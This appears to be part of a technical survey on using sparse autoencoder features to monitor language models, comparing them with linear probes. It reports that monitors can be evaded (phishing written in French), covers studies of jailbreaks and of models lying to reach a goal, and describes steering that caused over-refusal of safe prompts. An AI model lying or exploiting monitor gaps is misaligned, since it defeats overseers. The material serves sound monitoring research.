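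Choi and colleagues show that several features in their own dictionary share the role of one baseball feature from a ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M, including features for team names, pitching and field positions.

When a concept is split across several features, an obvious remedy is to raise an alarm if any of them fires. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested this approach on image models, using pictures that people had labelled. Their method picks the feature that best matches a label, removes the cases it covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops when adding another no longer helps. Groups of features chosen this way consistently matched the labels better than the best single feature did.

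Each feature added to a monitor brings its own false alarms. Ten features that each fire wrongly on one token in 10,000 can together fire wrongly on up to one in 1,000.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature survives and looks healthy. Let g be the direction for "directing someone to click" and h the direction for "unsubscribing from a mailing list", both of length one and at right angles. An ordinary click instruction has the activation g, and "click to unsubscribe" has g + h. The SAE could represent the second with two features, one along g and one along h. It could also use a single feature along g + h:

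| | Features active on "click to unsubscribe" | Sum of feature values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features for g and h | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One feature for g + h | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Using the single feature lowers the sparsity penalty under both ReLU and JumpReLU, and under TopK it frees a slot for another feature. But the encoder then has to stop the click feature from firing on unsubscribe links. It can do this with the weights g − h, which score 1 on ordinary instructions and 0 on "click to unsubscribe". If 30% of click instructions are about unsubscribing, the click feature's recall falls to 70%, although its label still looks right wherever it fires. A probe with the weights g would score 1 on both kinds of instruction.

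David Chanin and colleagues named this fault absorption and tested for it in *A Is for Absorption* (2025). They used the first letter of a word as the concept, because the spelling shows the right answer for every example. They found absorption in hundreds of SAEs for language models, and changing the width or sparsity wasn't enough to remove it. The Arabic feature's failure to fire on the prefix "al-" looks like the same fault.

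If fake password resets are common enough in the training text to have a feature of their own, the general feature for phishing may stop firing on them. For policy enforcement, standard forms of an attack like this would be the worst ones to miss.

### Hedging and the wrong L0

When two concepts tend to occur together and the dictionary has room for only one of them, it learns a feature that mixes the two. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this mixing to the reconstruction term of the loss, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity term. The mixing gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower.

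Suppose 20% of emails contain a click instruction, and the two concepts have directions of length one at right angles. If the SAE has one feature for both, and biases and penalties are ignored, the direction with the lowest error is 0.97 parts email and 0.23 parts click. The feature then has these values:

| Text | Feature value |
|---|---|
| An email without a click instruction | 0.97 |
| An email with a click instruction | 1.20 |
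| A click instruction outside an email | 0.23 |

The click instruction affects the feature's activation, but no threshold on that activation separates click instructions from everything else. A threshold of 1.1 detects the instructions in emails but misses the others, and small changes in how strongly the model represents the email would outweigh the instruction's effect. A linear probe on the original activation could still measure the click direction alone.

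A badly chosen L0 mixes features even if the dictionary is wide enough. An email that tells the reader to click needs two active features, one for the email and one for the instruction. If the SAE may use only one, it can reduce its error by learning a direction halfway between the two. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that an L0 that is too high also mixes features, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

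Korznikov and colleagues saw the effect on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test whose features are correlated. Raising the number of active features (L0) from 20 to 100 brought the learned directions closer to the true ones in all four designs. Average similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK. Explained variance also rose, but it would rise with a higher L0 in any case, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop raising L0.

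### Different features from different seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B, according to Delisle and Tan (2026) in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A developer who finds a good click feature in one dictionary might not have found one in a dictionary from another run.

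Delisle and Tan ranked features by importance, measured by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

They trace this to a few very large numbers in the activations, which put most of the variation along one direction, v. An SAE can rebuild a value of 10 along v in many ways. It can use one feature along v with the value 10, or two features with the value 7.07 each, along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, so that the parts along u cancel. The direction u is arbitrary, so it differs between runs. Removing only one of the pair leaves a stray contribution along u, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed feature seem important.

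When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. A penalty on feature values, like the one in the original ReLU design, had a similar effect. In Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% of the top-50 features reappeared without any correction.

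This helps researchers who select features by importance. It helps less with finding a named concept, because the features for a rare policy concept are unlikely to be among the 50 that matter most to the model's predictions, and the share of all features that recur stayed between 44% and 68%.

Training with more random seeds can help if the concept is common enough for some runs to learn it. If 30% of runs produce a good click feature, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one, and they cost about $240 in the Gemma example. But if the concept is too rare for a dictionary of this width, all ten runs will probably miss it.

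Comparing training runs is also an easy way to check a feature. In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, dictionaries that agreed more across seeds were also closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. In a real model, a feature that appears in two runs is therefore a better candidate than one that appears in only one, but this isn't proof, since the same error can appear in both runs.

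Individual features can change between training runs, but Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 finding that groups of features from different runs largely span the same space. A classifier that combines several features could therefore be more stable than an alarm based on a single feature, though its weights would have to be refitted for each dictionary.

### Concepts that don't lie along one direction

Some concepts vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied days of the week, years, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each form a curved shape, which for days of the week is a ring. Moving an activation along the curve changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses these shapes.

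An SAE can represent a ring compactly, with a small group of features that together span the plane in which it lies. It can also give each stretch of the ring its own feature, such as one per day. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama and kept only those with an explained variance above 0.85. These SAEs mixed the two solutions, with many overlapping features and no compact group. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

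An operator who wants to detect weekends could use a linear probe, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the ring of days and a single straight cut separates them from the other five. If the SAE has one feature per day, the operator has to find both weekend features. A policy concept that comes in degrees, such as how much pressure an email puts on its reader, could also be split across features. One feature might cover gentle reminders, another final warnings and a third open threats.

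Researchers can look for the scattered pieces of a concept afterwards, but they can't find them reliably. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to fire together or exclude each other, and used it to group features without labels. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions did not recover the groups, because features for neighbouring pieces of a curve can point in quite different directions. They consider the method a workaround, since features that respond to several things blur the groups.

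### What the dictionary leaves out

The concept may also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which can be much larger than it appears. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single dominant direction. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained. Across the models tested, with 64 active features, the unexplained share was 12–33%.

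The click instruction in the worked example at the start was lost this way, even though the error was only 2.5%. Delisle and Tan also cite earlier work that found much of an SAE's error can be predicted linearly from the activation. So the error isn't just random noise, and a probe on the original activation might find a concept in the error that no search of the features could.

A developer with labelled examples can find out where a concept was lost by training the same kind of linear classifier on different inputs:

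| Result on held-out examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It fails on the original activation | The model doesn't represent the concept linearly at this layer, or there are too few examples |
| It works on the activation but fails on the reconstruction | The SAE left the concept out |
| It works on the reconstruction but fails on the best five features | The SAE has split the concept finely, mixed it with others or spread it along a curve |
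| It works on the best five features but fails on the best one | The concept is absorbed or split into a few pieces |

Five features together catch only 20% of requests to grant access. Testing a classifier on the original activation would take minutes. If it fails, another dictionary for the same layer probably won't help, and the developer should try a different layer or a nonlinear classifier.

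### How far the remedies help

The most obvious remedy is a wider dictionary, which also reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for a concept to be split or partly absorbed during training. Peng and colleagues argue that the damage from splitting is temporary as width increases. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. They also tested prefixes, places and species, where general concepts contain specific ones. The two largest sizes recovered both kinds of concept best, and some general features disappeared at medium widths but returned at larger ones.

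This result is encouraging for a developer who wants one feature for all click instructions. But a vector for a whole text differs from the activation for one token, and the experiment doesn't show that the same recovery happens in a chat model.

Klotz and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for image models matched human labels better but tended to respond less reliably when the labelled property changed. They tested this with pairs of images that differed in one property, such as a bird's belly changing from solid to striped, and checked whether the features matched to that property switched on or off as they should. Part of the better match comes from having more candidate features, since even an untrained SAE scores higher when it is wider. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. For a policy monitor, paired examples like those used in the search can show whether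 the feature matched to each concept responds reliably.

Matryoshka training is designed to reduce absorption, but it doesn't solve the frequency problem. In the unequal-frequency test by Korznikov and colleagues, it found a few more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most common ones, and the total share of features it found stayed at 7–9%. On SynthSAEBench, its directions were further from the true ones than those of the other three designs. The method may also cause hedging, because its early features form a narrow dictionary that has to reconstruct the whole activation on its own.

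Cui and colleagues propose changing the loss. Their version multiplies the error in each coordinate of the activation by a weight:

loss = γ₁²(x₁ − x̂₁)² + γ₂²(x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Coordinates that mix many concepts should get smaller weights. Nobody can observe the mixing directly, so the method uses each coordinate's variance as a substitute and gives more weight to coordinates that vary more. On Pythia-160M, this raised the automatic labelling score in all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. With a milder weighting, the score fell slightly in two layers.

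A better labelling score is weak evidence of better recall. Weighting the loss by variance is also risky in models with very large activation values, because it could direct even more of the loss towards the dominant direction. The weights still apply to coordinates, so they don't make phishing count for more than football in training.

Choi and colleagues make a larger change by dropping the encoder. They also correct the feature values for the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes, and penalise features that fire together and point in nearly the same direction. Their method, ConSDL, recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those where TopK and ReLU failed. On real activations, its feature values agreed 13.3% better across seeds than the strongest alternative's, and its feature directions agreed 1.9% better.

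Despite this improvement, ConSDL was no better than BatchTopK at finding concepts. On 113 labelled text tasks, Choi and colleagues measured how well the best single feature separated positive from negative examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ConSDL scored 0.73 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2, and BatchTopK scored 0.73 and 0.75. ConSDL also tends to split concepts into narrower features. In an image model, one golden retriever feature in its small dictionary corresponded to six in the large one, for things like fur, tails and puppies. An operator who wants one alarm per concept would have to collect more features for each alarm.

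All four models in that comparison are small. The synthetic tests also didn't include features nearly as rare as the concepts that matter for many policies. By a rough calculation, the rarest feature in the hardest setting appeared in about one in 2,000 activations, or about 500 times in the million used for training. A concept that occurs in one token in ten million would have had about a 10% chance of appearing in that dataset at all.

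## Testing a feature against a linear probe

A developer who has already labelled examples to search a dictionary for a feature may as well train a linear probe on them too, and keep whichever detector catches more forbidden behaviour at the same false-alarm rate.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Both detectors should learn from the same examples. As with features, a developer who tries many dictionaries should pick one before looking at any test results.

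The test examples should come from a different source than the training examples. If every phishing email comes from one archive and every harmless email from another, a detector can score well by recognising the archive. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had this problem when they compared harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another. One of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions.

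A simple text baseline helps catch such mistakes. The developer can train a classifier on word and punctuation counts instead of the model's activations. If the classifier does as well as the probe, either the test is too easy or the policy doesn't need a monitor inside the model.

Most papers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random true case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would swamp an operator with false alarms. The table shows what it implies at strict thresholds if the scores for true and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width:

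| AUC | Recall with 1% false alarms | Recall with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

A monitor with an AUC of 0.95 could still miss nearly four in five cases. That estimate assumes that scores follow bell curves, but real scores don't follow them exactly, and the values of a feature that is usually zero are far from bell-shaped. The developer should therefore set the threshold at an acceptable false-alarm rate and measure recall there.

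Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless text. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless conversations, the developer can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Ordinary traffic can supply these conversations, though someone has to read the flagged ones in case they are real violations. Measuring recall takes fewer examples. With 200 real violations, a recall estimate of 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

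### A precise feature that fails the policy

Suppose a developer tests four detectors for "directing someone to click" on 1,000 phishing emails and 100,000 harmless ones, all from sources that played no part in training. The numbers are invented:

| Detector | Phishing caught with 10 false alarms | Phishing caught with 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 310 | 340 |
| Classifier on five features | 480 | 620 |
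| Classifier on word counts | 390 | 580 |
| Linear probe | 760 | 880 |

At the stricter threshold, the single feature raises 320 alarms, 310 of them correct, so it would look very accurate to anyone who judged it by reading the texts on which it fires.

Suppose the operator uses it on a million emails, of which 1,000 are phishing. It catches 310, misses 690 and raises about 100 false alarms. Three-quarters of the alarms are right, so reviewers, who see only the alarms, will think the monitor works well. If the phishing rule also requires a "creating content" detector with 90% recall, and the two detectors' misses are independent, the rule catches only 28% of the phishing emails.

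Lowering the threshold catches only 30 more phishing emails and produces ten times as many false alarms, because the feature's scores on most of the missed emails are no higher than on harmless text. Absorption can cause this. The word-count classifier also outperforms the feature, so the operator would do better to classify emails from their text than from the model's activations.

### Harmful intent behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

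In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a similar comparison. They tested whether detectors could recognise a user's harmful intent even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model past its refusal training. They labelled a prompt as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

They expected a probe to do better on prompts like those in training, but thought SAE features might do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so it can learn accidental patterns much more easily than a classifier limited to a few meaningful features.

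The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmless prompts that sound toxic. Some harmful prompts in each set contained jailbreaks, but the test set's jailbreaks were different and generally stronger.

The researchers also built harmless prompts around harmful text. A training prompt might ask how many words a dangerous request contains, while a test prompt might ask the model to repeat the request in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. A detector that only reacts to alarming vocabulary would wrongly flag these prompts as harmful.

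The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples properly. Classifiers with about 20 features could, and they also did well on new examples from the same sources. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, though, they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set.

They also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on the unfamiliar set. By the bell-curve table, the larger drop would cut recall from 98% to about 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Smith and colleagues didn't report recall, so this conversion is rough, but it shows how a small drop in AUC can greatly reduce a monitor's recall. The drop also shows that the reconstructions had lost some of the information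 the probe needed.

The team had trained its first SAEs without any real conversations, so it fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed about half the gap between the SAE classifiers and the probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch did no better, and adding the experiment's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the remaining gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would perform poorly. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so limiting the number of features would not favour the meaningful ones. They guess that several of these reasons apply.

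The researchers found the question-mark problem by inspecting SAE features, then cleaned the data for both methods, so the scores don't show this benefit of the SAEs. Without the cleaning, the probe might also have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on the unfamiliar set. A developer could therefore use an SAE to check the training data and then deploy the probe.

This test covered one concept at one layer of one model. But many policies concern something close to harmful intent, and the probe passed a test designed to give SAEs an advantage.

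### More than a hundred other tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test, using 113 datasets that are each built around a yes-or-no question. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The team used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

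Their experiment simulates how someone would choose a classifier in practice. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on the original activations, picked the best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. Then they repeated the process with classifiers built on 16 or 128 SAE features added to the options. If SAEs are useful, the classifiers picked from the larger set should have a higher test AUC on average.

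With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers expected this, since an SAE loses information, so they also tried conditions in which an ordinary classifier should struggle:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
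| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Shifted data | Test text translated or altered, 8 datasets | SAE classifiers often did worse |

They couldn't use the same selection method when the labels were wrong or the data had shifted, because the validation examples would have been misleading. Instead, they compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe.

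The scarce-data result matters most for a new policy, when the developer may have only a handful of examples. The imbalance test is less informative, because even its rarest positive class makes up 5% of the data, and phishing might be 50 times rarer than that in live traffic. The study also reports AUC rather than recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

A feature that tests well can still fail after deployment. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. The feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. If a click feature had the same fault, users could evade the monitor by writing phishing emails in French.

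The study also gives new reasons to distrust labels and high scores. One feature picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so a search for "Italy" would have missed it. Another separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

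SAEs did better on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A vote by three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single SAE feature matched the vote far more often than logistic regression did, probably because nobody had trained the feature's weights on the faulty labels. A policy team whose reviewers often disagree might see a similar benefit, but the flipped-label test suggests that such a benefit is unusual.

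In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, who led the paper, describe several early wins for SAEs that disappeared when they improved the baseline. They say they wanted SAEs to win. They still found that SAE features made it much easier to spot problems in a dataset, because websites already offer labels and examples for those features.

The DeepMind study and this one support each other, but they aren't fully independent because they share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both rely heavily on the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

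### A more favourable case

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more positive conclusion in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They found that SAE features did slightly better than the original activations at detecting misuse related to biology. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting.

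The method uses the whole prompt instead of one token. It takes each feature's highest value across the tokens and trains a classifier on those values. If a feature for dangerous viruses fires early in the prompt and one for growing cultures fires near the end, the classifier receives both values.

For comparison, Bricken and colleagues treated the original activations the same way, taking the highest value of each coordinate across tokens. This puts the activations at a disadvantage because single coordinates usually don't mean anything on their own. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The combined vector is (3, 3), which isn't the activation of either token. A probe with the weights (1, −1) would give the first token a score of 3 but the combined vector a score of 0.

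Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger comparison, a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

score = a₁(v · x₁) + a₂(v · x₂) + … + aₜ(v · xₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the activations of the prompt's tokens, v is a direction that scores each token, and the weights a₁ to aₜ add up to one. A second learned direction sets these weights, so a few important tokens can dominate the score.

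SAE classifiers that use only the last token beat the ordinary baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's highest value across the prompt raised the share to 19.6%, and adding the new probe to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%. The biology result could be one of the real wins, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to the dataset.

In a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, SAE classifiers beat probes on safety-related datasets. The classifiers used the entire dictionary and read the whole prompt, while the probes read only one token. A classifier that uses every feature is also too large for a person to inspect.

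Using more than one token is clearly worth trying for a policy monitor. The advantage comes mostly from combining information across the prompt, which a linear probe can do without a sparse autoencoder.

### Features labelled "deception"

A developer worried that a model lies might search a dictionary for features labelled "deception" and watch those. DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) tested this idea in *The Secret Agenda*. They put 38 models in a situation where lying would help them reach a goal, and models from every family lied. They then studied the features of the Llama and Gemma models that had dictionaries available.

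Features with automatic labels about deception rarely fired while the models lied. The researchers also tried and failed to stop the lying by changing the values of more than 100 of these features.

One plausible reason is that a feature labeled "deception" may fire on stories about liars without tracking whether the model itself is lying. A phishing monitor could have the same problem if it relies on a feature that fires on articles warning about phishing rather than when the model writes phishing emails.

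In a separate test about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked at the pattern of activity across many features. Deceptive and compliant responses formed separate groups in their plots. This suggests the dictionaries contain some information about deception, but separation in a plot is much weaker evidence than recall on new cases. DeLeeuw and colleagues had limited resources and call their findings preliminary.

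Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE classifiers did.

### Whether newer dictionaries do better

These tests used dictionaries from 2024 or earlier, or fine-tuned versions of them, so better training methods might have changed the result. Kantamneni and colleagues checked for improvement over time by comparing eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better in classifiers with 16 features, but the difference was not statistically significant.

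In 2026, Delisle and Tan tested whether their correction for a dominant direction also leads to better classifiers. In one model, the correction reduced the reconstruction error outside that direction by 34%. But when they built classifiers from 20 features for four text tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, the correction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. They didn't compare these classifiers with a probe on the original activations, and none of the tasks was a safety concept.

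Their measurements rule out one possible explanation for the earlier results, that a dominant direction had greatly inflated the explained variance of the autoencoders Kantamneni and colleagues used. Those autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where the share of variation left unexplained is typically only 2–5% larger outside the dominant direction than for the whole activation. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, it is typically about twice as large, so a developer shouldn't assume that its explained variance is comparable with that of the original Gemma Scope.

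Delisle and Tan also cite a more hopeful result by Saraswatula and Klindt. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction made small groups of SAE features better classifiers, even though reconstruction got worse. Better detectors may therefore require a training goal beyond lower reconstruction error.

### What a losing classifier says about the dictionary

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation of its results. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly split every activation into concepts that people understand, a classifier limited to a few of its features might still not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

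Suppose harmful intent depends on 200 clues, such as secrecy, weapons and requests to avoid detection, and a perfect dictionary has one feature for each. A classifier limited to 20 of those features would be less accurate than a probe that can use all 200. A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh made a similar point and added that their study used the same layer for every task. If the model doesn't represent a concept directly at that layer, a probe can still combine many weak clues, but a classifier limited to a few features can't.

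Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted a slightly worse score from the SAEs, but he thought a large gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He also said this experiment wasn't the only reason he changed his mind.

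Marks is right about the classifiers with few features, but his objection doesn't apply to the probe that Smith and colleagues trained on reconstructions. That probe could use everything the SAE had kept, and it still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. A perfect dictionary would reproduce the activation exactly, so flaws in the dictionary must cause at least part of the gap.

Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this, using a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. Those gains are much smaller than the drop the shift had caused.

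A policy team doesn't have to settle this argument, because it needs a detector with high recall, which a dictionary may not provide even if it is scientifically valuable.

### Why DeepMind turned to other work

Along with these results, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They called the harmful-intent results disheartening but said those results alone didn't justify the change.

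The team cited similarly disappointing results from Kantamneni and colleagues on classifiers, Farrell and colleagues on removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and Wu and colleagues on steering. When SAEs did succeed in clear comparisons with other methods, it was mostly on narrow tasks or simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern that programmers use to search text). If SAEs were a big step forward, the team argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

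Smith and colleagues also cited known faults of SAEs, such as absorption and low recall, and the difficulty of explaining what features mean at low activation values. They doubted that researchers could fix all of these problems and speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

Despite this decision, the DeepMind team kept SAEs as a tool, recommended them for investigating puzzling behaviour and encouraged research on their specific faults. Several of the same people released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. The team also suggested looking for cheaper ways to train dictionaries of acceptable quality, citing the "major up front cost" of training. This partly supports Rozenfeld and colleagues' complaint about expense, although the DeepMind team had been training whole suites of SAEs.

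They were more enthusiastic about probes. They were surprised that probes did almost perfectly on a seemingly complex concept, and they expect that developers could already use probes to monitor advanced models with little compute.

### Acting on a feature

An operator might still want a feature to steer the model, usually by adding the feature's direction to the activation at a chosen strength. In principle, the operator could strengthen a refusal feature or weaken a feature for click instructions without retraining the model.

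A clear label is a poor guide to which features will work. Wang and colleagues compared interpretability with steering across their 90 SAEs. For steering, they used AxBench, the 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which covers both concept detection and steering. A language model rates each steered output from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The steering score is

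3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is zero if any of the ratings is zero. An output that mentions the concept but ignores the user's request therefore earns nothing.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was about 0.3. In a random pair of the 90 SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the steering score by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, interpretability and steering were no longer correlated.

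Even a feature that controls the right behaviour can damage other behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the features that were active during its refusal, fewer than 100 in all. They then fixed candidate features at a high value, one at a time, and measured how often the model refused a sample of 250 other prompts.

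The best feature generalised well beyond Molotov cocktails. The table shows its effect on prompts from a safety benchmark called WildGuard, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (MMLU) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K):

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
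| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refuses nearly every unsafe prompt but also two-thirds of the safe ones. Some of the safe prompts imitate jailbreaks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The drop in knowledge and mathematics scores is harder to justify, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in those tests. The model was giving wrong answers, and on the multiple-choice questions it chose option C far too often.

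Steering also reduced the success rate of multi-message attacks from 55.9% to 32.6% at the higher setting. A safety instruction reduced it to 29.4% with almost no effect on knowledge or mathematics, so an operator should try the instruction first.

The damage doesn't seem to be specific to refusal. When O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature for philosophy, the test scores could fall even further, and the model generated the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Poor reconstruction isn't an obvious explanation, because they added the SAE's error back to the activation. They suggest a wider dictionary might allow more precise steering, but didn't test one. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered the knowledge score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

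O'Brien and colleagues propose steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe. This would spare most users the side effects, but the operator would still need an accurate classifier. When that classifier is confident a prompt is unsafe, the operator can refuse it without steering the model.

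## Supplying a missing concept with targeted data or labels

If a dictionary has no usable feature for a policy concept, a developer can retrain it on text where the concept is common. If that fails, they can use labels to reserve features for the concept, or drop the dictionary and train a detector on labelled examples alone. Each step requires people to specify in advance more of what they want.

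### Making a rare concept common

A feature for a rare concept, such as the earlier example of advice on getting past a bank's identity check, does little to lower an SAE's loss. If the developer collects text in which that advice appears on one token in 10,000 instead of one in ten million, the same feature lowers the average loss by a thousand times as much. The developer has to choose the subject of the text but doesn't have to label it.

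In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a small sample to find such text. For physics, they searched a large web corpus for documents similar to a 9,200-token sample of research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens. They then fine-tuned an existing 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2B on those documents. The experiments took under 12 hours on four GPUs, which costs less than $100 at the price assumed earlier.

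Searching for documents by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when the test text came from a different source. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on other text, probably because the SAE learned the sample's format.

Muhamed and colleagues checked whether rare concepts had gained features by looking at the ten tokens that each feature most promotes in the model's output. The specialised SAE's features covered more of the rare physics tokens than the features of an SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus. This is indirect evidence, since a feature can promote a word without reliably detecting the idea behind it.

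They also ran a practical test with a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers tried to remove this reliance by setting gender-related features to zero. They specialised the SAEs for this task with 8 million tokens of text, retrieved using five biographies.

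| | General SAEs | Specialised SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on the biographies | 602 | 908 |
| Accuracy on the worst-served group | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| The same, after retraining the classifier | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy with only 4,096 features per SAE | 48.6% | 78.8% |

The experiment in the last row most closely resembles the problem of a missing concept. Muhamed and colleagues cut each dictionary to an eighth of its width, which removed features the task needed, and fine-tuning on related text recovered most of the loss. With the full dictionaries, though, retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the specialised SAEs' advantage. The model also had only 70 million parameters, and gender is not a rare concept.

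Retrieval concentrates examples but can't create them. A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains only about 1,000 examples of something that appears once in ten million. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried changing the loss so that badly reconstructed tokens count for more:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

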